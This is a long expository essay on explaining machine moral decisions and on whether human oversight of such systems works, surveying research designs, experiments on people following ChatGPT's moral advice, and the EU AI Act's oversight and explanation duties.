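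A dilemma in this sense is a situation that falls short of the user's standards, which is different from a conflict between values. The researchers first tried a definition closer to the ordinary meaning, where a dilemma exists whenever no action is at least as good as all the others on every value. Every situation then counted as a dilemma. An action scoring 0.9 on all four values would be in conflict with one scoring 0.900001 on the first value and 0 on the rest. Thresholds avoid such absurd questions, but they also let an agent settle some real conflicts without asking.

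The researchers also tried to define the contexts automatically. When the program grouped dilemmas by how the agent had classified the situation, 10,000 steps produced 1,826 groups, which would have meant too many questions. Clustering by distance also failed, because a change from 2:00 to 2:01 may make no difference to a user, while a drop in comfort from 50 to 49 per cent might. The researchers concluded that people should set the boundaries between contexts.

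In a simulation of 10,000 steps, the program asked its user to define a context 42 times, mostly near the beginning. It also reduced the options from 45 to an average of four by removing those that were worse in every respect or nearly identical to others. This suggests the number of questions is manageable, but the user was one of the researchers, who knew what the thresholds and contexts meant. Chaput and colleagues say they still need to study people who aren't experts.

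Another result suggests that the explanations could mislead users. With 20 different sets of priorities, the agents' average score for the environment was always around 0.2, and Chaput and colleagues think the agents could have explored better. If a user required 50 per cent on the environment, such an agent would probably report a dilemma almost all the time. The user would conclude that comfort and the environment were in conflict, even if the agent had simply failed to find a better action. An accurate message would be "I know of no action that meets your standards", and a developer would need to know how thoroughly the agent had searched.

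The system stores what the user chose in each context but not why. It can faithfully explain a later action by citing the user's choice in a similar situation. But if the user had been saving energy because a neighbour was ill, the system would keep saving energy after the neighbour recovered, unless the user could include the illness in the context.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes corrections that include reasons. An authority called a moral judge names the duty the agent should have followed and the fact that gave rise to it. In one example, an agent crossing a bridge learns to prioritize rescuing people from the water over taking care not to push others off the bridge. A later correction can reverse the priority. Learning a reason has an advantage over remembering a single action because the agent can apply the reason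 to new situations. However, the judge in this example is a rule-based program, so it can't show whether people would give clear and consistent corrections.

Other recent work also leaves open what part people should play. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) presents a method for robots whose priorities change order with context, and tests it in simulation and on a mobile robot. It assumes that experts supply the priorities or that a program can infer them from experts' data, and acknowledges that setting them is an ethical matter. *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) presents a project for 2026 and 2027 on using arguments both to build reward functions and to explain them. The project is meant for designers, who need not be AI experts.

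### Negotiating on behalf of two users

Chaput's program asks one user about a conflict between her own values. When two users disagree, their machines could negotiate. In 2023, Memon, Scoccia and colleagues proposed a design for this. Their example is two self-driving cars competing for the same parking space at a hospital, each carrying a passenger with an emergency.

Each passenger has uploaded an ethical profile, a list of principles in order of importance. The cars exchange offers about who will park where, and each car evaluates the offers by its own passenger's principles. These principles count as private preferences, which a car may sometimes violate, but every agreement must comply with traffic laws, which are public rules. If the cars can't agree, they follow only the public rules.

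The outcome depends on the negotiating tactic as well as the profile. Suppose a passenger's principles are, in order, to help people in greater need, to keep promises and to save fuel. Taking the space would violate only the first principle. Giving it up would violate the other two, because she would be late for an appointment she promised to keep and the car would use extra fuel. The car would give up the space if its tactic were to protect the most important principle, but would take it if the tactic were to minimise the number of violations. Memon and colleagues allow both tactics. "The car followed your values" would therefore be an incomplete explanation, and a passenger who did not know about the tactics could reasonably object to either result.

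Explaining the outcome to the other passenger is harder still. He may need to know how urgent her emergency was, but that is private medical information. He also couldn't tell whether her car had reported more urgency than there was. If the negotiation fails, the public rules might give the space to whichever car arrived first. That would be easy to explain but would take neither emergency into account.

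Memon and colleagues published the design before building the system, which they planned to implement and test later. Passengers only state their principles and destination in advance, and the cars settle the conflict. This may be sensible when someone is having a heart attack, but much less so when there is time to ask the passengers.

### Reflecting together on fairness

People's principles can also be wrong or have unforeseen consequences. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2024) propose that people and machines examine such principles together. Their approach combines a method from engineering with one from philosophy.

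The philosophical method is wide reflective equilibrium. The Andersons borrowed from Rawls the idea of adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other, and the wide version adds background theories, such as psychological findings about how people make decisions. None of the three always takes priority. A judgment about a case can overturn a principle, and a theory about human bias can cast doubt on a judgment.

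The engineering method is a loop that computer scientists designed for systems that manage themselves. Jonker and colleagues give people a part in every step:

1. Monitoring: the machine tracks measurable signs that a value is at risk, such as a measure of fairness, and the person watches for signs that it cannot measure. Either can raise a concern.
2. Analysis: the person and the machine explain the concern to each other and ask questions until they have a common understanding of it.
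3. Planning: they discuss what to change, who will change it and how to tell whether the change has worked. The person has to agree to the result, and the system records the reasoning.
4. Execution: they carry out the plan and monitor it, and can reopen the discussion if it goes badly.

All four steps draw on a shared store of principles, judgments and background theories. The principles might be rules or measures, and the judgments might be decisions that people have accepted.

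The worked example is an imagined extension of the Pocket Negotiator, an existing program that helps people bargain. A user wants to negotiate fairly with someone poorer than she is. The program offers her three principles of fairness. Equity makes each side's share proportional to what it invested, equality gives both sides comparable outcomes, and need gives more to the side that needs more. She chooses need, and the program marks the deals that satisfy it.

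The other party then rejects an offer that clearly favours him. The program detects that his own offers all aim at equal outcomes, and it shows her the evidence. She talks to him, realises that she has hurt his pride, and suggests that he also do a job for her that she would find very useful. Suppose the original deal was worth 40 points to her and 70 to him. If the job is worth another 30 to her and takes him little effort, each side now gets about 70.

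The machine pointed out a pattern in the offers, but it could not have discovered that his pride was hurt, since it doesn't follow the conversation. She also found a deal that satisfied both need and equality instead of choosing between them. The story illustrates well what the person and the machine can each add, but Jonker and colleagues made it up to show how the system should work. The existing program plots offers by their estimated value to each side and has no definition of fairness.

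Two-way explanation is the most demanding part of the proposal. In the systems discussed so far, the machine explains itself and the person accepts, rejects or chooses. Here the person also has to explain her objection in terms the machine can use. If she thinks an offer is unfair because the other party once did her a favour, none of the three principles covers her reason. Jonker and colleagues let users ask for a new property to be defined and suggest that the program could learn from disagreements, although they expect this to be difficult.

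The machine may also treat its collection of accepted decisions as fixed and report each departure as a fault, which would put the person under constant pressure to conform. Reflective equilibrium requires that people can also correct old decisions in light of new judgments.

### Moral advisers and Socratic assistants

Philosophers have debated how much of the reasoning such a machine should do. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts and judges them impartially and consistently. No person can do this, but a machine could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would work from the user's own principles. For example, a shopper who wanted to avoid products made with child labour could have the adviser investigate the suppliers and recommend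 what to buy.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected in 2020 that the user of such an adviser has too little to do. She chooses her values at the start, and the machine then does most of the reasoning. She may act more consistently without becoming better at moral thinking, and she has little reason to reconsider her values. They proposed a Socratic assistant, which would question the user instead of telling her what to do. It would supply facts, ask her to clarify her terms, point out gaps in her arguments and make her aware of her limitations, such as bias.

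The nurse whose patient refuses a blood thinner could use either the adviser or the Socratic assistant. If she told the adviser that she values independent choices and wants to prevent serious harm, it might recommend speaking to the patient without her daughter in the room. The Socratic assistant might ask, "If her daughter were pressing her to accept the treatment, would you still doubt that the choice was her own?" If the nurse realised that she would not doubt it, she might have been using autonomy as an excuse to get the answer she wanted.

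Lara and Deckers are right that this could change her mind in a way that a recommendation would not. But a nurse with five minutes to spare may need an adviser's answer more than help with her moral reasoning, and a shopper who wants facts about suppliers doesn't necessarily want to discuss what she means by "child labour". A machine could also combine the two designs by questioning the nurse when she sets her principles, giving her direct advice later, and returning to questions if she rejects the advice. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023) likewise connects advisers with the study of moral dilemmas, where a person most needs to do some of the thinking.

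The difference also affects what each machine has to explain. The adviser must faithfully explain how it got from the user's principles to its recommendation, since otherwise she can't tell whether the recommendation follows from them. The Socratic assistant has less need to explain its process, because the nurse can assess an objection on its merits however the assistant produced it. It only has to justify the objection, since its reasons don't become hers unless she accepts them.

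However, questions can steer someone as effectively as advice. An assistant that asked only about the daughter's pressure, and never about the woman's own reasons for refusing, would lead most nurses to the same conclusion. A nurse might believe she had reached it by herself. She would therefore need a faithful explanation of why the assistant chose those questions.

Both proposals were philosophical designs, with no working system or experiment. Anyone can now easily build a simple version of either by instructing a language model to give advice from a list of principles or to respond only with questions. It would be much harder to show that people reason better after using it.

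### Who has the last word

The proposals give different people the last word, and some give it to nobody at the moment of decision.

| Proposal | Who needs an explanation, and of what | Who has the last word on a particular decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Wang and Qu | Annotators, of how developers will use their labels; people affected, of whose labels and criteria the system follows | The machine, once people have approved it for use |
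| WeBuildAI | Staff, of how the models voted; participants, of how their own model ranks recipients | A member of the charity's staff |
| Chaput and colleagues | The user, of each option's effect on the four values | The user in a new kind of dilemma; otherwise the machine |
| Memon and colleagues | Both passengers, of the agreement and the tactics behind it | The two cars, within public rules |
| Jonker and colleagues | The person and the machine, of each other's concerns | The person using the system |
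| Moral adviser | The user, of how the advice follows from her principles | The user |
| Socratic assistant | The user, of why it asks these questions | The user |

The right to overrule a machine is of little use to someone who doesn't know it has made a choice. Chaput's user hears only about situations that fall below her thresholds, and after 42 answers she might hear nothing for thousands of steps. She could ask for a weekly sample of the choices the agent made on its own, including some that met her thresholds. This would take her a few minutes and could reveal thresholds that were too low and contexts that were too broad.

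The person who makes the final decision may also not be the one who bears the consequences. Chaput's user decides how her building trades off cost against fairness to the neighbours, but the neighbours have no say. Chaput leaves open whether users should be able to set preferences that make their agent ignore a moral value altogether. WeBuildAI handles the problem of unrepresented people better than the others because the organisations that receive the food help to design the program, although the people who eat it do not.

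In the blood thinner case, most of these arrangements leave out the patient. Even if the nurse has complete authority over the care system and understands all of its explanations, a competent patient still decides whether to take the medicine.

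## Whether explanations help people to oversee moral decisions

A nurse who has the final say over a care system's recommendation may still be a poor check on it. She may not know why the system recommends trying again with a patient, or she may read a persuasive explanation and agree too quickly. Some philosophers argue that she needs an explanation before anyone can fairly hold her responsible for the decision. But experiments on how people respond to machine advice suggest that an explanation may not make her better at catching mistakes.

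### Why responsibility might require an explanation

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a human resources manager, Herbert, and a Black woman, April, who applies for a management job. If Herbert rejects April because of her race and gender, she can blame him. If a fully automated system does the same, there may be nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues give two reasons to avoid such a responsibility gap. People who may face blame tend to take more care, and April deserves to have someone own up to the wrong. Their argument then has four premises:

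1. Closing the gap often requires a human in the loop, which here means a person who sees the system's recommendation and makes the final decision.
2. That person is directly responsible for a decision only if he is in a position to know what he is doing, including what makes it morally significant.
3. He often can't know this without an explanation of the recommendation.
4. Reason explanations are especially well suited to giving him this knowledge.

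In support of the first premise, they point out that developers, certifiers and buyers all contribute to an automated decision, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen how the system would treat April. The system might be the least biased one anyone could build, in which case its developers did nothing wrong. Herbert is a better candidate because he makes this particular decision.

The person closest to a decision can be easy to blame without deserving most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the most obvious candidate for responsibility, according to Baum and colleagues, was the operator in the car. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although crash investigators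 also criticised its safety practices. Baum and colleagues accept that companies may share responsibility, and that full automation may be better when there is no time for a person to decide or very little is at stake.

The second premise is a common view in philosophy. Suppose someone flips a light switch and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert may know that he is rejecting April without being able to know that he is discriminating against her.

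However, people can be responsible for their own ignorance. Baum and colleagues stipulate that Herbert has good grounds to trust the system because a reputable body has accredited it. But hidden bias in hiring software is now so well known that ignorance may not excuse a manager who follows unexplained rankings for years. April could blame such a manager for relying on the system at all, even if he couldn't have known what it did in her case.

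### Herbert and the system disagree

A case of disagreement supports the third premise. Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language. The system ranks her lower, though still in the top ten. It may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary.

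Herbert could instead rely on the system's track record, and defer to it if it had been right in most earlier disagreements. Baum and colleagues reply that he and the system may have equally good records, and that a track record can be hard to establish for a task like hiring. A company rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, and moral decisions often have no agreed measure of success.

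The fourth premise concerns what the explanation should contain. Herbert and the system may disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about how the facts should affect the decision. Suppose both know that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school. The system no longer counts the degree in her favour and treats the bribe as evidence of poor integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, also discounts the degree but thinks her rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

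A reason explanation would show him which facts the system treated as reasons, which facts cancelled or weakened other reasons, and how strong each reason was. A counterfactual explanation might show him only that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. He still wouldn't know whether the bribe counted against April or merely cancelled the value of her degree.

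Many systems don't contain recognisable reasons. Baum and colleagues suggest taking reasons from a simpler model that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar applicants. But two models can give the same recommendations for April and everyone like her while relying on different information. Herbert might then settle the disagreement by considering reasons that the original system never used. HERA and MedEthEx avoid this problem because they store their reasons explicitly, whereas a language model's written reasons may leave out what changed its answer.

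The argument is a good reason to think that Herbert needs reasons to decide well, but it doesn't show that he would use them well. He could read an accurate explanation, miss the sign of discrimination and reject April, who would not get the job even though she could blame him for the decision.

### How people respond to moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, tested whether people follow moral advice that they have reason to doubt. They ran three online experiments and analysed the answers of 1,593 people in the United States. Each participant imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger, as a recruiter filling a job, a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or a health official filling a place on a kidney waiting list. An adviser said that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. Participants then marked their inclination on a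 scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger), and the researchers counted any score below 50 as a decision for the friend.

| Adviser | Shift towards the friend when the adviser called it acceptable (points) | Favoured the friend: adviser called it unacceptable | Favoured the friend: adviser called it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
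| Algorithm whose basis was unknown | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 (not statistically significant) | 28% | 27% |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice but followed the advice of the algorithm that imitated criminals. The algorithm's influence did not differ statistically from that of an impartial person. So telling people where the advice came from, a basic form of transparency, did not stop them from following a source they would have distrusted in human form.

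The comparison with the criminal is slightly weaker than it looks because Krügel and colleagues ran the algorithm's half of the third experiment before the human half, so participants were not randomly assigned to one of the two advisers. The proportion of men also differed between the groups, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for sex, age and other characteristics. Following the advice also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because both choices are defensible.

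Most participants did not notice that the advice had influenced them. About three-quarters said they would have made the same judgment without it, but more than half thought that most other participants would have judged differently. Reviewers who believe that advice affects only other people have little reason to guard against its influence.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found the same pattern with a real chatbot. In December 2022, soon after its release, ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers showed these answers to people who then had to judge a moral dilemma. There were 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the Bavarian research institute bidt.

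One of the dilemmas was whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. After reading ChatGPT's advice for pushing him, 63 per cent of participants thought it right to do so, compared with 25 per cent after reading advice against it. When the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*, 80 per cent of participants believed the advice would not influence them.

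*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again influenced people much as an expert's did, but not on every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes how ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If a whole hospital relied on one model, an update could shift many nurses' judgments in the same direction at once, without any single nurse seeing anything unusual. ChatGPT's 2022 answers are now mainly of historical interest, because newer versions no longer take sides when they recognise the trolley problem.

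Reviewers may also benefit from a machine's bad decision. In *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), the same three researchers found that people assigned to correct a machine took advantage of its bad decisions instead. They tentatively recommend reversing the roles, so that the person decides and the machine checks. In a seminar presentation, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human in the loop (a person who reviews the machine's decisions) "a placebo rather than a panacea".

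### Whether reasons change moral judgments

If people followed bare advice blindly but judged reasoned advice carefully, neither version of the argument about Herbert would face a serious problem. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether people do this by removing the arguments from ChatGPT's answers. In May 2023, 1,269 people judged the bridge dilemma after reading advice for or against the sacrifice. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser.

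| Source and form of the advice | Thought it right to push: advice in favour | Thought it right to push: advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to people's judgments, although participants rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people follow any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and then persuade themselves that it was plausible. *Justification optional*, the published version, presents this explanation more cautiously.

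Another possibility is that participants learned nothing new from the arguments. Almost anyone can see that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a man to his death is terrible. Herbert's case is different because the system may have detected a pattern that he has missed. The experiment therefore shows that familiar moral arguments add little to advice, but it is weaker evidence about explanations that contain unfamiliar facts.

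Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a small Russian study, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They gave 18 dilemmas to 165 people, divided between a control group and three groups that heard other answers before giving their own. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against the usual moral view. One group heard the answers from six actors on a video call. Another heard them in a robotic voice that supposedly belonged to an AI system, and the third heard the same voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

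The AI that gave reasons influenced people much more than the AI that gave none. The difference was large, at 0.80 standard deviations, and brought the AI's influence close to that of the six people. However, the researchers' description of their measure is confusing. They treat closeness to a set of reference answers as conformity, but they say those answers came from the control group, who heard no advice, so closeness would normally be a sign of independence. The result needs repeating with a clearer measure.

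If the Russian study's result holds up, it may differ from that of the bridge experiment partly because the AI in the Russian study recommended unusual answers. People may accept an ordinary recommendation without a reason, but accept a surprising one more readily when it comes with a principle. That would be bad for oversight, because surprising recommendations are often the ones a reviewer most needs to question. The researchers also wrote the AI's reasons themselves, so the reasons did not explain how any system had decided.

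People care which reasons an adviser gives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States. They then showed the participants three AI advisers discussing eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but for other reasons. Another reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third reasoned from those values and recommended the option they favoured.

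When participants chose which adviser to ask about a dilemma, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision (40 per cent of choices). This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. Twelve per cent wanted none of the three advisers for consultation, while 38 per cent wanted none of them to act on their behalf.

This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that many people will listen to an adviser that disagrees with them. But Park and colleagues measured which advisers people preferred, not whether people noticed bad advice. They also had a language model use either value to justify either option, which shows how easily a system could exploit the preference. A care system that learned that a nurse values independence could present almost any recommendation as respecting independence.

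### Explanations on tasks with right answers

When a task has a right answer, researchers can directly measure whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines over-reliance as accepting a system's incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision to it. Under-reliance is rejecting good advice. An explanation that only makes people agree with the system more often will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

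In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent of the time with them, a difference that may be due to chance. Even with explanations, they accepted about three-fifths of the incorrect advice.

The overall score can hide this. Suppose a system with these rates makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. People would get about 64 answers correct without explanations and about 67 with them, and the whole gain would come from accepting more of the correct recommendations. A hospital that looked only at the total might conclude that explanations had made its nurses better at oversight, even though the nurses had become no better at catching errors.

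*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared averages using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between them in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Explanations from the system made no statistically significant difference.

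The relative ability of the person and the machine mattered much more. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
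| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This makes sense, since someone who can't recognise a fake review will struggle to tell when the machine has misjudged one.

These systems are older than today's, and results about birds and hotel reviews may not apply to moral decisions. If people can't agree whether a nurse or a care system makes better moral decisions, they can't tell which row of the table fits that pair. Still, the results count against assuming that a reviewer who receives an explanation will improve the outcome.

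Some designs try to make people think before they agree with a machine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes remedies that explain the system from remedies that get users to consider the evidence for themselves. One remedy of the second kind, "cognitive forcing", may require users to record their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Another method, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

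Herbert happened to protect himself by ranking the applicants before he saw the system's list. A nurse could do the same by writing down whether she would try again with the patient, and why, before opening the recommendation. She would then at least notice if she changed her mind, which most participants in the experiments on moral advice apparently failed to do.

### What the EU AI Act requires

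European law requires both human oversight and explanations, but for different people. The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their purpose, such as hiring or assessing creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

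Article 14 requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for signs of trouble;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
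- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

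Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision, so it allows a supervisor to watch and intervene only when necessary. It also does not expressly require the system to give a reason for each recommendation. Herbert's employer might comply by giving him training, general information about the system's accuracy and a tool for interpreting its scores. Even then, he might not be able to tell why he and the system disagree about April.

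Article 86 gives the person affected, here April, the right to ask the company for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the systems in Annex III, when a decision based on one of them has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws make certain exceptions to it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

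The wording leaves open how much April would learn. She could be told, "The system ranked you tenth, and our manager relied on its ranking and your work history." That describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not which facts produced the ranking. A 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on older data protection law comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation. It held that people subject to certain automated decisions are entitled to an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

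The woman who refuses a blood thinner may have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III. If the care system is high-risk only because it is a medical device, she has no such right, although Article 14 still covers the nurse's oversight.

These duties do not yet apply in full. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as Herbert's, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Article 14, so it is less clear whether the amendment postponed it too. Even if it didn't, companies may find it hard to explain decisions based on systems whose suppliers do not yet have to make them interpretable.

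### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's advice and correcting its errors. As a result, the policies make it look safe to use algorithms that are too flawed or controversial to use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

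The experiments on advice and explanations support the first objection. The second is a political claim and harder to test, but the temptation it describes is real. A hospital that doubts a care system's moral judgment can still buy the system and promise that a nurse will always have the final say. That promise is easy to make, and it discourages people from asking whether the hospital should use the system.

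People sometimes catch a machine's errors. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a risk-assessment tool to display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They were trained and had other information about the families, which suggests that independent knowledge of a case may help people oversee decisions more than an explanation of the score would.

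A second reply is that the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, not just to be present. This partly answers Green's concern, but an organisation could satisfy all of these conditions on paper without checking whether its overseers catch mistakes. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to approve these justifications before the agency could go ahead.

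Baum and colleagues could add that even imperfect oversight gives people like April somebody to hold responsible. This defence is weak if the overseer had no realistic chance of noticing the problem. Baum and colleagues themselves hold that someone who couldn't have known what she was doing isn't responsible for it, so appointing such a person hides the responsibility gap without closing it.

Green's criticism seems right about untested oversight, but it doesn't rule out oversight that works. A hospital could test its nurses' oversight by occasionally inserting bad recommendations into a training exercise, such as advice to press a patient who has refused on settled religious grounds. If nurses usually approved them, with or without an explanation, the hospital would know it couldn't rely on their review. The exercise would have to use cases with agreed answers, so it wouldn't test how well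 nurses handle controversial ones.

### A recorder for inquiries after harm

Explanations can also help when nobody caught a mistake in time. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight data recorders. It would continuously record what the robot's sensors detected and relevant data about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why an accident happened. Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots.

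An investigator has more time than a nurse at the bedside, can call in experts, and already knows that something went wrong. If a patient refuses treatment and dies after a care system stops bringing it up, the investigator might learn from a record that somebody had scored the refusal as fully autonomous although the patient was frightened and confused.

How much the record explains depends on the system. For a program like MedEthEx, it could include the clause that decided the case, while for a neural network it might contain little more than inputs, outputs and a mass of numbers. But if the hospital has kept the same version of the network, the investigator can still test it by changing one input at a time.

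The record should also cover the people who oversee the system. If it shows that the nurse approved 200 recommendations in a row at four seconds each, the hospital can hardly claim that she was overseeing the system. It might also show that she objected twice and a manager overruled her. Nurses could find this monitoring intrusive, and a hospital might use it to discipline them instead of improving the system, so somebody independent should control access to the record. Aviation has long had a similar concern about cockpit recordings of pilots' conversations.

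The AI Act requires less. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't expressly require the logs to include the reasons for each decision. Six months may also be too short, because a rejected applicant or a bereaved family can take longer to discover that a machine was involved.
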